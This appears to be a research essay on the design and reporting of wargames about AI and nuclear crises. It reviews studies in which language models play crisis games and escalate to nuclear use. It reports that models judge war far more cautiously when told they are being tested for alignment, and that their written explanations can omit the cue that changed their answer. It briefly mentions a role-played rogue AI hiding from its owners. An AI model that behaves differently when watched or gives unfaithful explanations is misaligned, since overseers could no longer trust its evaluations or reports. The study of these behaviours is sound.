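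Three players each lead a country. They play cards to build towns and cities, trade, or attack with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons, and they can negotiate treaties through public or private messages. The rules fix what every action does, so the game needs no adjudicator. The software records each move and message, so researchers can look up whether a game went nuclear and in which round.

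*Evidence of the unthinkable* uses SIGNAL to address an old dispute about tailored nuclear weapons, such as low-yield ones. Critics fear that leaders would be more willing to use a smaller weapon. The paper measures how such weapons affect the point at which players use nuclear weapons, and compares the result with a survey experiment based on situations from the game. Surveys are much cheaper, so if the two methods agreed on questions of this kind, researchers could save games for questions that depend on interaction.

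Thousands of people visited SIGNAL, but three rarely arrived at the same time, and players complained of waiting several minutes for a match. Members of the research team took turns on "play duty", joining whenever somebody was waiting. When a player's connection failed, the others could continue with a computer-controlled replacement. Researchers need to exclude games with team members or replacements from an experiment, because team members know what the game is testing and the replacements aren't human. Most of the games used for research came from paid players, though about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public.

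Sandia and Berkeley researchers later built Tantalus, a game that records when a threat deters a player, which historians cannot observe. Players choose an action, receive any threats from their rivals, and can then change their minds (Booth and Reddie 2026, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*). A player who plans an attack but backs down after a threat has been deterred. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped cyberattacks about as often as conventional attacks, but players made threats far less often when facing a cyberattack. Threats to retaliate with cyber weapons worked less well than nuclear threats.

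Tantalus may exaggerate how often threats work, because players who know they will get a second chance can plan an attack they are only half committed to. Still, its turn structure would suit questions about AI. One player could plan to train a much more powerful system, another could threaten to bomb the data centre, and researchers could count how often the first player called off the training.

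### What a standardised game leaves out

Schneider and colleagues gave their teams no opponent and no adjudicator so that they could compare the teams directly. Other State invades in the second scenario regardless of what a team did in the first. The teams' choices therefore have few consequences, which are on Schneider's own list of what makes a wargame, and the exercise isn't a game at all by Schelling's definition. Green and Armstrong's tests suggest that role-playing is accurate because an opponent can respond. Without one, a team's discussion may be little better as evidence than a good survey, though players do have to persuade one another.

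SIGNAL keeps the opponents but limits what players can do. Whetzel and colleagues also acknowledge that people who play in person give the game more time and attention, form more natural connections, and can ask a moderator to explain a rule. They tried to hold players' attention with time limits and with graphics borrowed from commercial video games. Both make a session more gripping but no more like governing a country. However, private messages let players scheme in secret more easily than they could around a table.

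Fixing the options in advance does the most harm when the subject is poorly understood. A researcher who had standardised Intelligence Rising in 2020 would have left start-ups out of every run. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame invented a cyberattack, which they could do only because the researchers let them describe their own plans.

A sensible order is to run a few open games first, pick one decision that seems to depend on one fact, and then standardise only that decision. The blame experiment is ready to be standardised. With 42 groups of five players for each of its two versions, it needs 420 people, fewer than the International Crisis Wargame recruited. The AI Futures exercise is not ready, because each run contains dozens of decisions and nobody knows which of them determines the ending.

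### Can language models supply the missing runs?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play a crisis game for very little money, and could quickly produce 84 runs, or 8,400. But those runs might not reveal anything about people, which is an old worry about computers in wargames. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations of crises may mislead policymakers because they cannot capture the complexity of real crises.

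*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares 107 national security experts with language models in the same two-move game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 available actions and differed systematically on the rest. Some of the agreement may not be real, because 107 people playing in teams make too few decisions to reveal small differences.

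The number and aggressiveness of the models' actions also depended on whether the researchers asked for a written discussion between the players or only for the team's choices. The written discussions contained little real interaction. The models could not reflect the players' backgrounds and preferences, so researchers cannot use them to study whether, for example, former diplomats decide differently from generals.

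### Payne's nuclear games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play only each other, as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

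In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or raised its nuclear alert, and both sides did so in 95% of games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
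| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Articles about the study have said that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. That is possible, since a game counts if either side uses one, but this figure makes the models look more alike than their individual rates do.

The highest figure for all-out war needs the most careful interpretation because Payne's rules occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already severe choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

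In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. This looks like an extreme form of the last-turn effect, but Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so the scenarios might explain some of the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline could separate the two effects.

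None of the models ever chose one of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. By contrast, 9% of human teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, and the Cold War officials in Pauly's records mostly held back too. The games differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much more aggressive models are than people. But it is too large for researchers to substitute models for people without checking, and Payne himself says that AI simulation is useful only when researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning.

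In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie, who worked on SIGNAL, call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because a wargame exists to study human judgement. Games between models are evidence about the models. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy, from which they learn, contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down or accepting defeat.

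### Is it the model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest another explanation. They put two nuclear-armed AI players, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let them set their own aims. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players still defused the crisis. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

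They suspect that the objective, rather than the model's disposition, causes the escalation. They also admit that a few runs of three versions can't settle the question, and that their game differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Their players had no set goals at first, and they wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Testing both explanations is easy with models. Researchers could run the same crisis with and without a goal, and with and without a menu, 100 times for each of the four combinations, and repeat the test with several models.

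Evidence shows that an AI player's instructions matter a great deal. When an AI played Russia in the Arctic game for NATO attachés, it never made a nuclear threat, which Russian specialists found unrealistic. NSI says one likely reason is that its instructions penalized escalation. That was a single game, but Chupilkin has measured the effect of a much smaller change in instructions.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five facts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, in all 32 combinations, and asked each question ten times. He then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added, for 12,800 answers in total. The added sentence cut average willingness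 from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered it in every model. The most influential fact was the probability of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and the number of civilian victims for 12 with it.

Both averages rest on 6,400 answers, but neither is the models' true view of war. Repetition made each average precise but didn't show which would apply in a real crisis. Repeated answers from the same model are also correlated, like those from players at the same table. With the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, 6,400 answers from 20 models would count as about 66 independent ones. Chupilkin allowed for this by using the model, rather than the answer, as the unit for his margins of error.

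Language models give a written reason for every move, which people rarely do. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words. Much of a wargame's value lies in the players' reasons, so these explanations would be very useful if they were accurate. But Chupilkin cites research showing that models' explanations can leave out the cue that changed their answer.

Large archives can also contain runs that no model played. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a game about the sovereignty of Greenland, sorted its 3,615 games by the technical traces each had left. It labelled 2,185 as real exchanges with a model and 1,160 as the output of a stand-in program, and could not classify the other 270. None of the games in Danish or Chinese was clearly real, so the study bases its main conclusions on the English ones.

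### Better players or better stand-ins?

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames. Matlin and colleagues think language models are fast approaching human experts at strategic planning and will one day surpass them. Military organisations have begun to use the models in open-ended games, where players describe their moves in ordinary language, and the results could influence large decisions. Matlin and colleagues therefore want more research on whether such systems are safe and whether people can understand their reasoning.

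If the forecasts about strategic skill are right, models will become worse substitutes for human players in studies of how people decide. A model that plans better than any person would still help a general find the best plan, but a researcher who wants to know what a tired and frightened cabinet would do needs players that make the cabinet's mistakes.

Models are the right players for roles that models would fill in reality. Payne's games are direct evidence about how GPT-5.2 behaves when it controls a simulated arsenal, and League and Dawson want AI in wargames partly because governments will probably use it in real crises. For the same reason, models could advise the human players in a game, who would be free to ignore the advice.

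Models can also help designers before people play. If a hundred games between models nearly all end in an attack on the last turn, the designers should look for a fault in the rules. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to check scenarios for inconsistencies, prepare answers to players' likely questions and search the notes after the game.

Researchers could test where models can replace people by running the four versions of the International Crisis Wargame with models as players and checking whether only the teams with an exploit use nuclear weapons. But the results have been public since 2023, so a model might reproduce them from memory. An unpublished experiment would be a fairer test.

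### When more runs stop helping

Suppose that 30% of real cabinets would mobilise troops in some crisis, but that 60% of groups do so in a game, because the players are too bold or the scenario pushes them. The game is then wrong by 30 points in the long run, an error that statisticians call bias. If p is the rate in the game and n the number of runs, the typical error of the game's result is:

√(bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

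The typical error is 34 points with ten runs and 30 points with 1,000. The larger study would also be more misleading, because its 95% confidence interval would run from 57% to 63%, which excludes the truth. The interval for ten runs would run from 30% to 90%, so wide that few people would put much faith in the result.

If better players or a fairer scenario lowered the rate in the game to 45%, ten runs would have a typical error of 22 percentage points, much less than the error from 1,000 runs of the original game.

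Nobody can calculate the bias of a game about an AI crisis, because there is no real-world rate to compare its results with. Organisers can still see how much the results change when they vary the players, the premises or, with language models, a single sentence of the prompt. Once the margin of error is smaller than those changes, they should spend money on varying the game rather than on more runs.

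## How should the lessons of a game be recorded and reported?

Most people will know a game only through a report, however many times organisers run it. To turn a remark at the table into a published lesson, somebody has to notice it, write it down or remember it, group it with similar remarks and put the result into words. Mistakes at any of these steps can distort the lesson, even if the game itself went well.

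### What gets written down

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising are badly placed to take notes, because four teams plan at the same time in separate "headquarters". A facilitator working alone can hear at most a quarter of the discussion, so she learns every move but misses most of the reasoning behind it.

RAND's exercises are easier to record because everybody sits at one table and the notetakers have no other job. In the games about a Chinese information campaign, Arnold and colleagues had notetakers use a standard template, which makes the seven games easier to compare. But using a template means deciding before the game what is worth noting. If the headings in the rogue AI exercise matched what Smith and colleagues set out to collect (questions, missing capabilities and missing plans), a notetaker would have an obvious place for "we need a way to shut these systems down" but none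 for "the power companies can already do that". Notes taken this way will produce a list of things to build, however good the country's defences are. A heading for things that players thought already worked would help.

Players can also write their own records. *国際政治学における分析手法としてのウォーゲームの活用* (栗田 [Kurita], 2025), a Japanese review of wargaming in international relations, reports that the researchers behind the International Crisis Wargame mainly analysed the teams' written plans and used surveys and the game controllers' notes as support. Organisers of AI games could give each team five minutes at the end of a turn to write down what it did, why, and what it expected the others to do. This would add up to half an hour in a six-turn game. Players might give tidier reasons than the ones they acted on, but no notetaker would have filtered their accounts.

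### What people remember

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had almost 200 hours of play to draw on, but they had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied mostly on the facilitators' memories. A war over Taiwan is easier to remember than a turn in which two teams kept a promise, so the facilitators probably overestimated how much conflict there was.

Suppose a secret treaty violation appears on 12 of the 17 forms, a rate of 71%. Violations could have occurred in none of the other 26 games or in all of them, so the rate across all 43 could be anywhere from 28% (12/43) to 88% (38/43). The facilitators' memories narrow that range, but nobody can check by how much, and "often" would describe most of it. The 17 forms would be a better guide to the other games if the facilitators had chosen at random which games to record.

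The questions put to the facilitators matter too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked them which insights about AI "need to be communicated to decision-makers and policymakers". People will naturally answer with warnings they already think are important, whether they learned them from a game or a newspaper. The facilitators were also asked how their own views had changed, which is closer to what a reader needs. But ChatGPT came out halfway through the four years of games, so they can't easily separate what the games taught them from what everybody was learning. It would have been more useful to ask each of them to name a belief that changed during a particular game and describe what happened in that game.

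Players in the same game may also take away different lessons, as Becca Wasser warned when she ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Gordon, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). Organisers can measure this by asking every player to write down one lesson before the debrief, when they haven't yet heard the most confident person's version. If 12 players write eight different lessons, the organisers shouldn't report one of them as the game's lesson.

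### Which remarks count as the same lesson?

An analyst who combines notes from several games has to decide which remarks belong together. The remark "We should call Beijing" could go under cooperation with China, or under identifying the attacker if the speaker wanted to ask whether China did it.

To test the grouping, two analysts can sort the same remarks without consulting each other. Suppose that each puts 80 out of 100 remarks under "cooperation with China", and that they agree on 74 of the 100. This sounds good, but two people who each chose 80 remarks at random would agree on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

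κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.06 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The analysts would barely agree on what the theme means, so a count of how often it came up would be of little use. If they agreed on 94 remarks, κ would be 0.81.

Arnold and colleagues looked for themes that recurred across their games. This is a sensible way to find out what players usually worry about, but it can discard a good idea that only one player had. A report can list such ideas separately and give the number of games each came up in.

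### When players "find" something

Arnold and colleagues write that players "found that adversary narratives succeed not because they were convincing" but because the people they targeted already tended to distrust the government and AI companies. The verb "found" implies that this is true, which "said" or "believed" would not. The sentence also changes tense. "Succeed" is about hostile messages in general, while "were convincing" seems to be about the messages in the game.

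The sentence could mean any of three things, and RAND could word each so that readers would know which one it meant. The number of games in the table is invented.

| Kind of claim | Possible wording | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | In five of the seven games, players said the campaign worked because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. | The notes |
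| Inference | We think real campaigns would work for the same reason, because studies of propaganda point the same way. | The studies |
| Premise | We told players that the campaign was working among people who distrusted the government and AI companies. | The briefing |

At least part of the claim was a premise of RAND's scenario, in which China's campaign "exploited domestic grievances". The designers had already decided that the grievances existed and that China could use them. The summary doesn't quote the briefing, so its readers can't tell whether the designers also told players why the messages worked. If they did, the players were repeating the scenario; otherwise, they were giving their opinion about people who weren't in the room. Either way, the players couldn't see how the same messages would have affected people who trusted the government, and the claim needs that comparison.

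RAND then states the finding without mentioning the players. Its headline is "Trust in AI is a national security variable", and one of its recommendations is to treat public trust as a national security priority, partly by retraining workers. Retraining may be a good policy, but a reader who sees only the recommendation could think the games had tested it.

Another of RAND's headlines is that attribution of such campaigns "is slow". RAND's evidence is that players struggled to decide who was responsible in a useful amount of time. Each game lasted two hours and had no real intelligence agencies working on the problem, so the games can show that the decision is confusing, but not how many days it would take.

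Gruetzemacher and colleagues present their findings as lessons from "this simulated environment" in their abstract, but drop the qualification in places. Their list of recurring patterns says that "China is generally more consistent and rational" than the United States in its efforts to reduce risk. A careful reader of the paper can work out that "China" means the players in the Chinese roles, but someone who saw the sentence on a slide could not. Writing "players acting as China" would make this clear.

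Smith and colleagues did this better. They wrote in a single sentence that the rogue AI would be hard to stop because of how far it had spread in the scenario, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence also quotes that premise.

### What military organisations expect of a report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's research wargames in *Defense Analysis* (2023). Officials named ten guides that they used to judge quality, including handbooks from the war colleges, a British manual and three books by private authors. GAO identified 13 principles that the guides had in common, covering how to design, run, document and analyse a game. The officials preferred to keep several guides because games vary so much. That is reasonable for designers, but someone reading reports from several organisations has to work out which standard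 each one followed.

GAO also found that no branch of the armed forces had a standard course or qualification for wargamers. The Military Operations Research Society, a professional body, offers a five-day certificate course, but none of the services treats it as a formal qualification. Officials at one military command told GAO about a wargame in which they suspected an aerospace company of promoting systems it sold. A report should therefore say who ran the game, what they sell, and who paid for it.

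Britain's recent approach, set out in the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, is more specific about findings. The hub opened in 2024, and its staff include a team from Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory. Before a game, the lead designer and lead analyst agree on what data to collect and how to analyse it. Afterwards, the analysts separate "first impressions" (unverified observations from an initial look at the data) from "findings" (which have been through the planned analysis). They check findings against the research question and, where they can, earlier studies and lessons.

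The hub also uses its Wargaming Evidence Framework Approach to rate quality, validity and confidence. Staff set the levels they need before the game and judge at the end which levels they reached. Setting the levels first stops people from lowering their standards after they see a result they like. A ministry choosing AI research topics could accept low confidence, while one deciding whether to seize a data centre should demand much more. The hub's booklet names the three ratings but does not explain how to assign them, so outsiders can't yet apply them to other games.

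The hub shows preliminary findings to the commissioner, the person who ordered the game, within 48 to 72 hours. The written report, with any necessary caveats, usually follows two to four weeks later. Seeing the findings early lets the commissioner correct factual mistakes, but it also lets them ask for softer wording. The hub could protect itself by keeping the first version and recording each change the commissioner requested. The framework began as part of BAE Systems' bid to supply the hub's wargaming staff, so an independent test would be more persuasive than the hub's own account of its success.

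### Keeping records without exposing the players

The Pentagon set up a shared repository for its wargames in 2015, but GAO found in 2023 that most organisations did not have to contribute to it. Some officials found it hard to use, several didn't know it existed, and others wrongly believed it was no longer maintained. The Army and Navy kept or were building their own systems, with no regular way to exchange the contents. As a result, officials could not effectively compare many games about the same opponent. The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, including one for department-wide standards for reporting wargame data.

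Most Pentagon wargames are secret, which explains some of this. Games about AI have a different problem, which is that a former official may speak freely only if nobody will quote her afterwards. Removing her name may not be enough. If only one person in the room used to work at the Treasury, "a former Treasury official" identifies her to anyone who has seen the guest list. Organisers could instead label each remark with a broad category, such as former official, student or researcher, which would still let other researchers test whether former officials and students want different things.

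Some content is sensitive no matter who said it. If the person playing a rogue AI thinks of a good way for the AI to hide from its owners, the organisers should probably not publish the details. They could still report that there was a plan, which experts judged it workable, and which abilities the facilitator had simply granted.

Organisers of AI games could also ask players before the start to agree to the release of full notes after ten years. Pauly's study of nuclear restraint was possible because somebody had kept the records of Cold War games, but a label as brief as "Poland crisis" was hard to interpret later, so organisers could keep the complete briefing with the notes.

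The Hoover Institution's online wargaming archive makes some material available, but not always with permission to reuse it. Its copy of the article by Lin-Greenberg and colleagues carries a notice that forbids reuse beyond fair use without the copyright owner's written permission. If an archived scenario carried the same notice, another team could study it but might need permission to adapt and run it. Designers who want others to test their AI games could release the rules and briefings under an open licence.

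### A checklist, applied to RAND's rogue AI exercise

Readers can ask these eight questions of any report on a game. The answers here describe Smith and colleagues' report on the exercise in which AI agents attack American infrastructure.

| Question | RAND's rogue AI report |
|---|---|
| What did the designers decide in advance? | Clear. A table summarises the scenario, including the AI's responsibility for the attack. |
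| How many runs were there, and who played? | Clear. There were four runs with different players, and a table describes them. |
| What changed between runs? | RAND discloses small changes to the scenario. |
| Who recorded the game? | Dedicated notetakers. |
| How many people or groups held each view? | Often only "many participants". |
| Can readers tell players' opinions from facts? | Mostly, though players at one point "recognized" that they would need a plan. |
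| Who paid, and what might they want? | RAND names its donors, several of whom also fund work on AI risk, and states that they have no influence over findings. |
| Can outsiders check the notes and the briefing? | No. The report has no appendix containing them. |

Each of the four runs had 10 to 16 players, for a total of 40 to 64, so "many" could mean 15 or 50. Instead of "many", RAND could give the number of runs in which players raised each point, and it could print both turns' briefings in an appendix. Counting would probably take an afternoon, since there are only four sets of notes.
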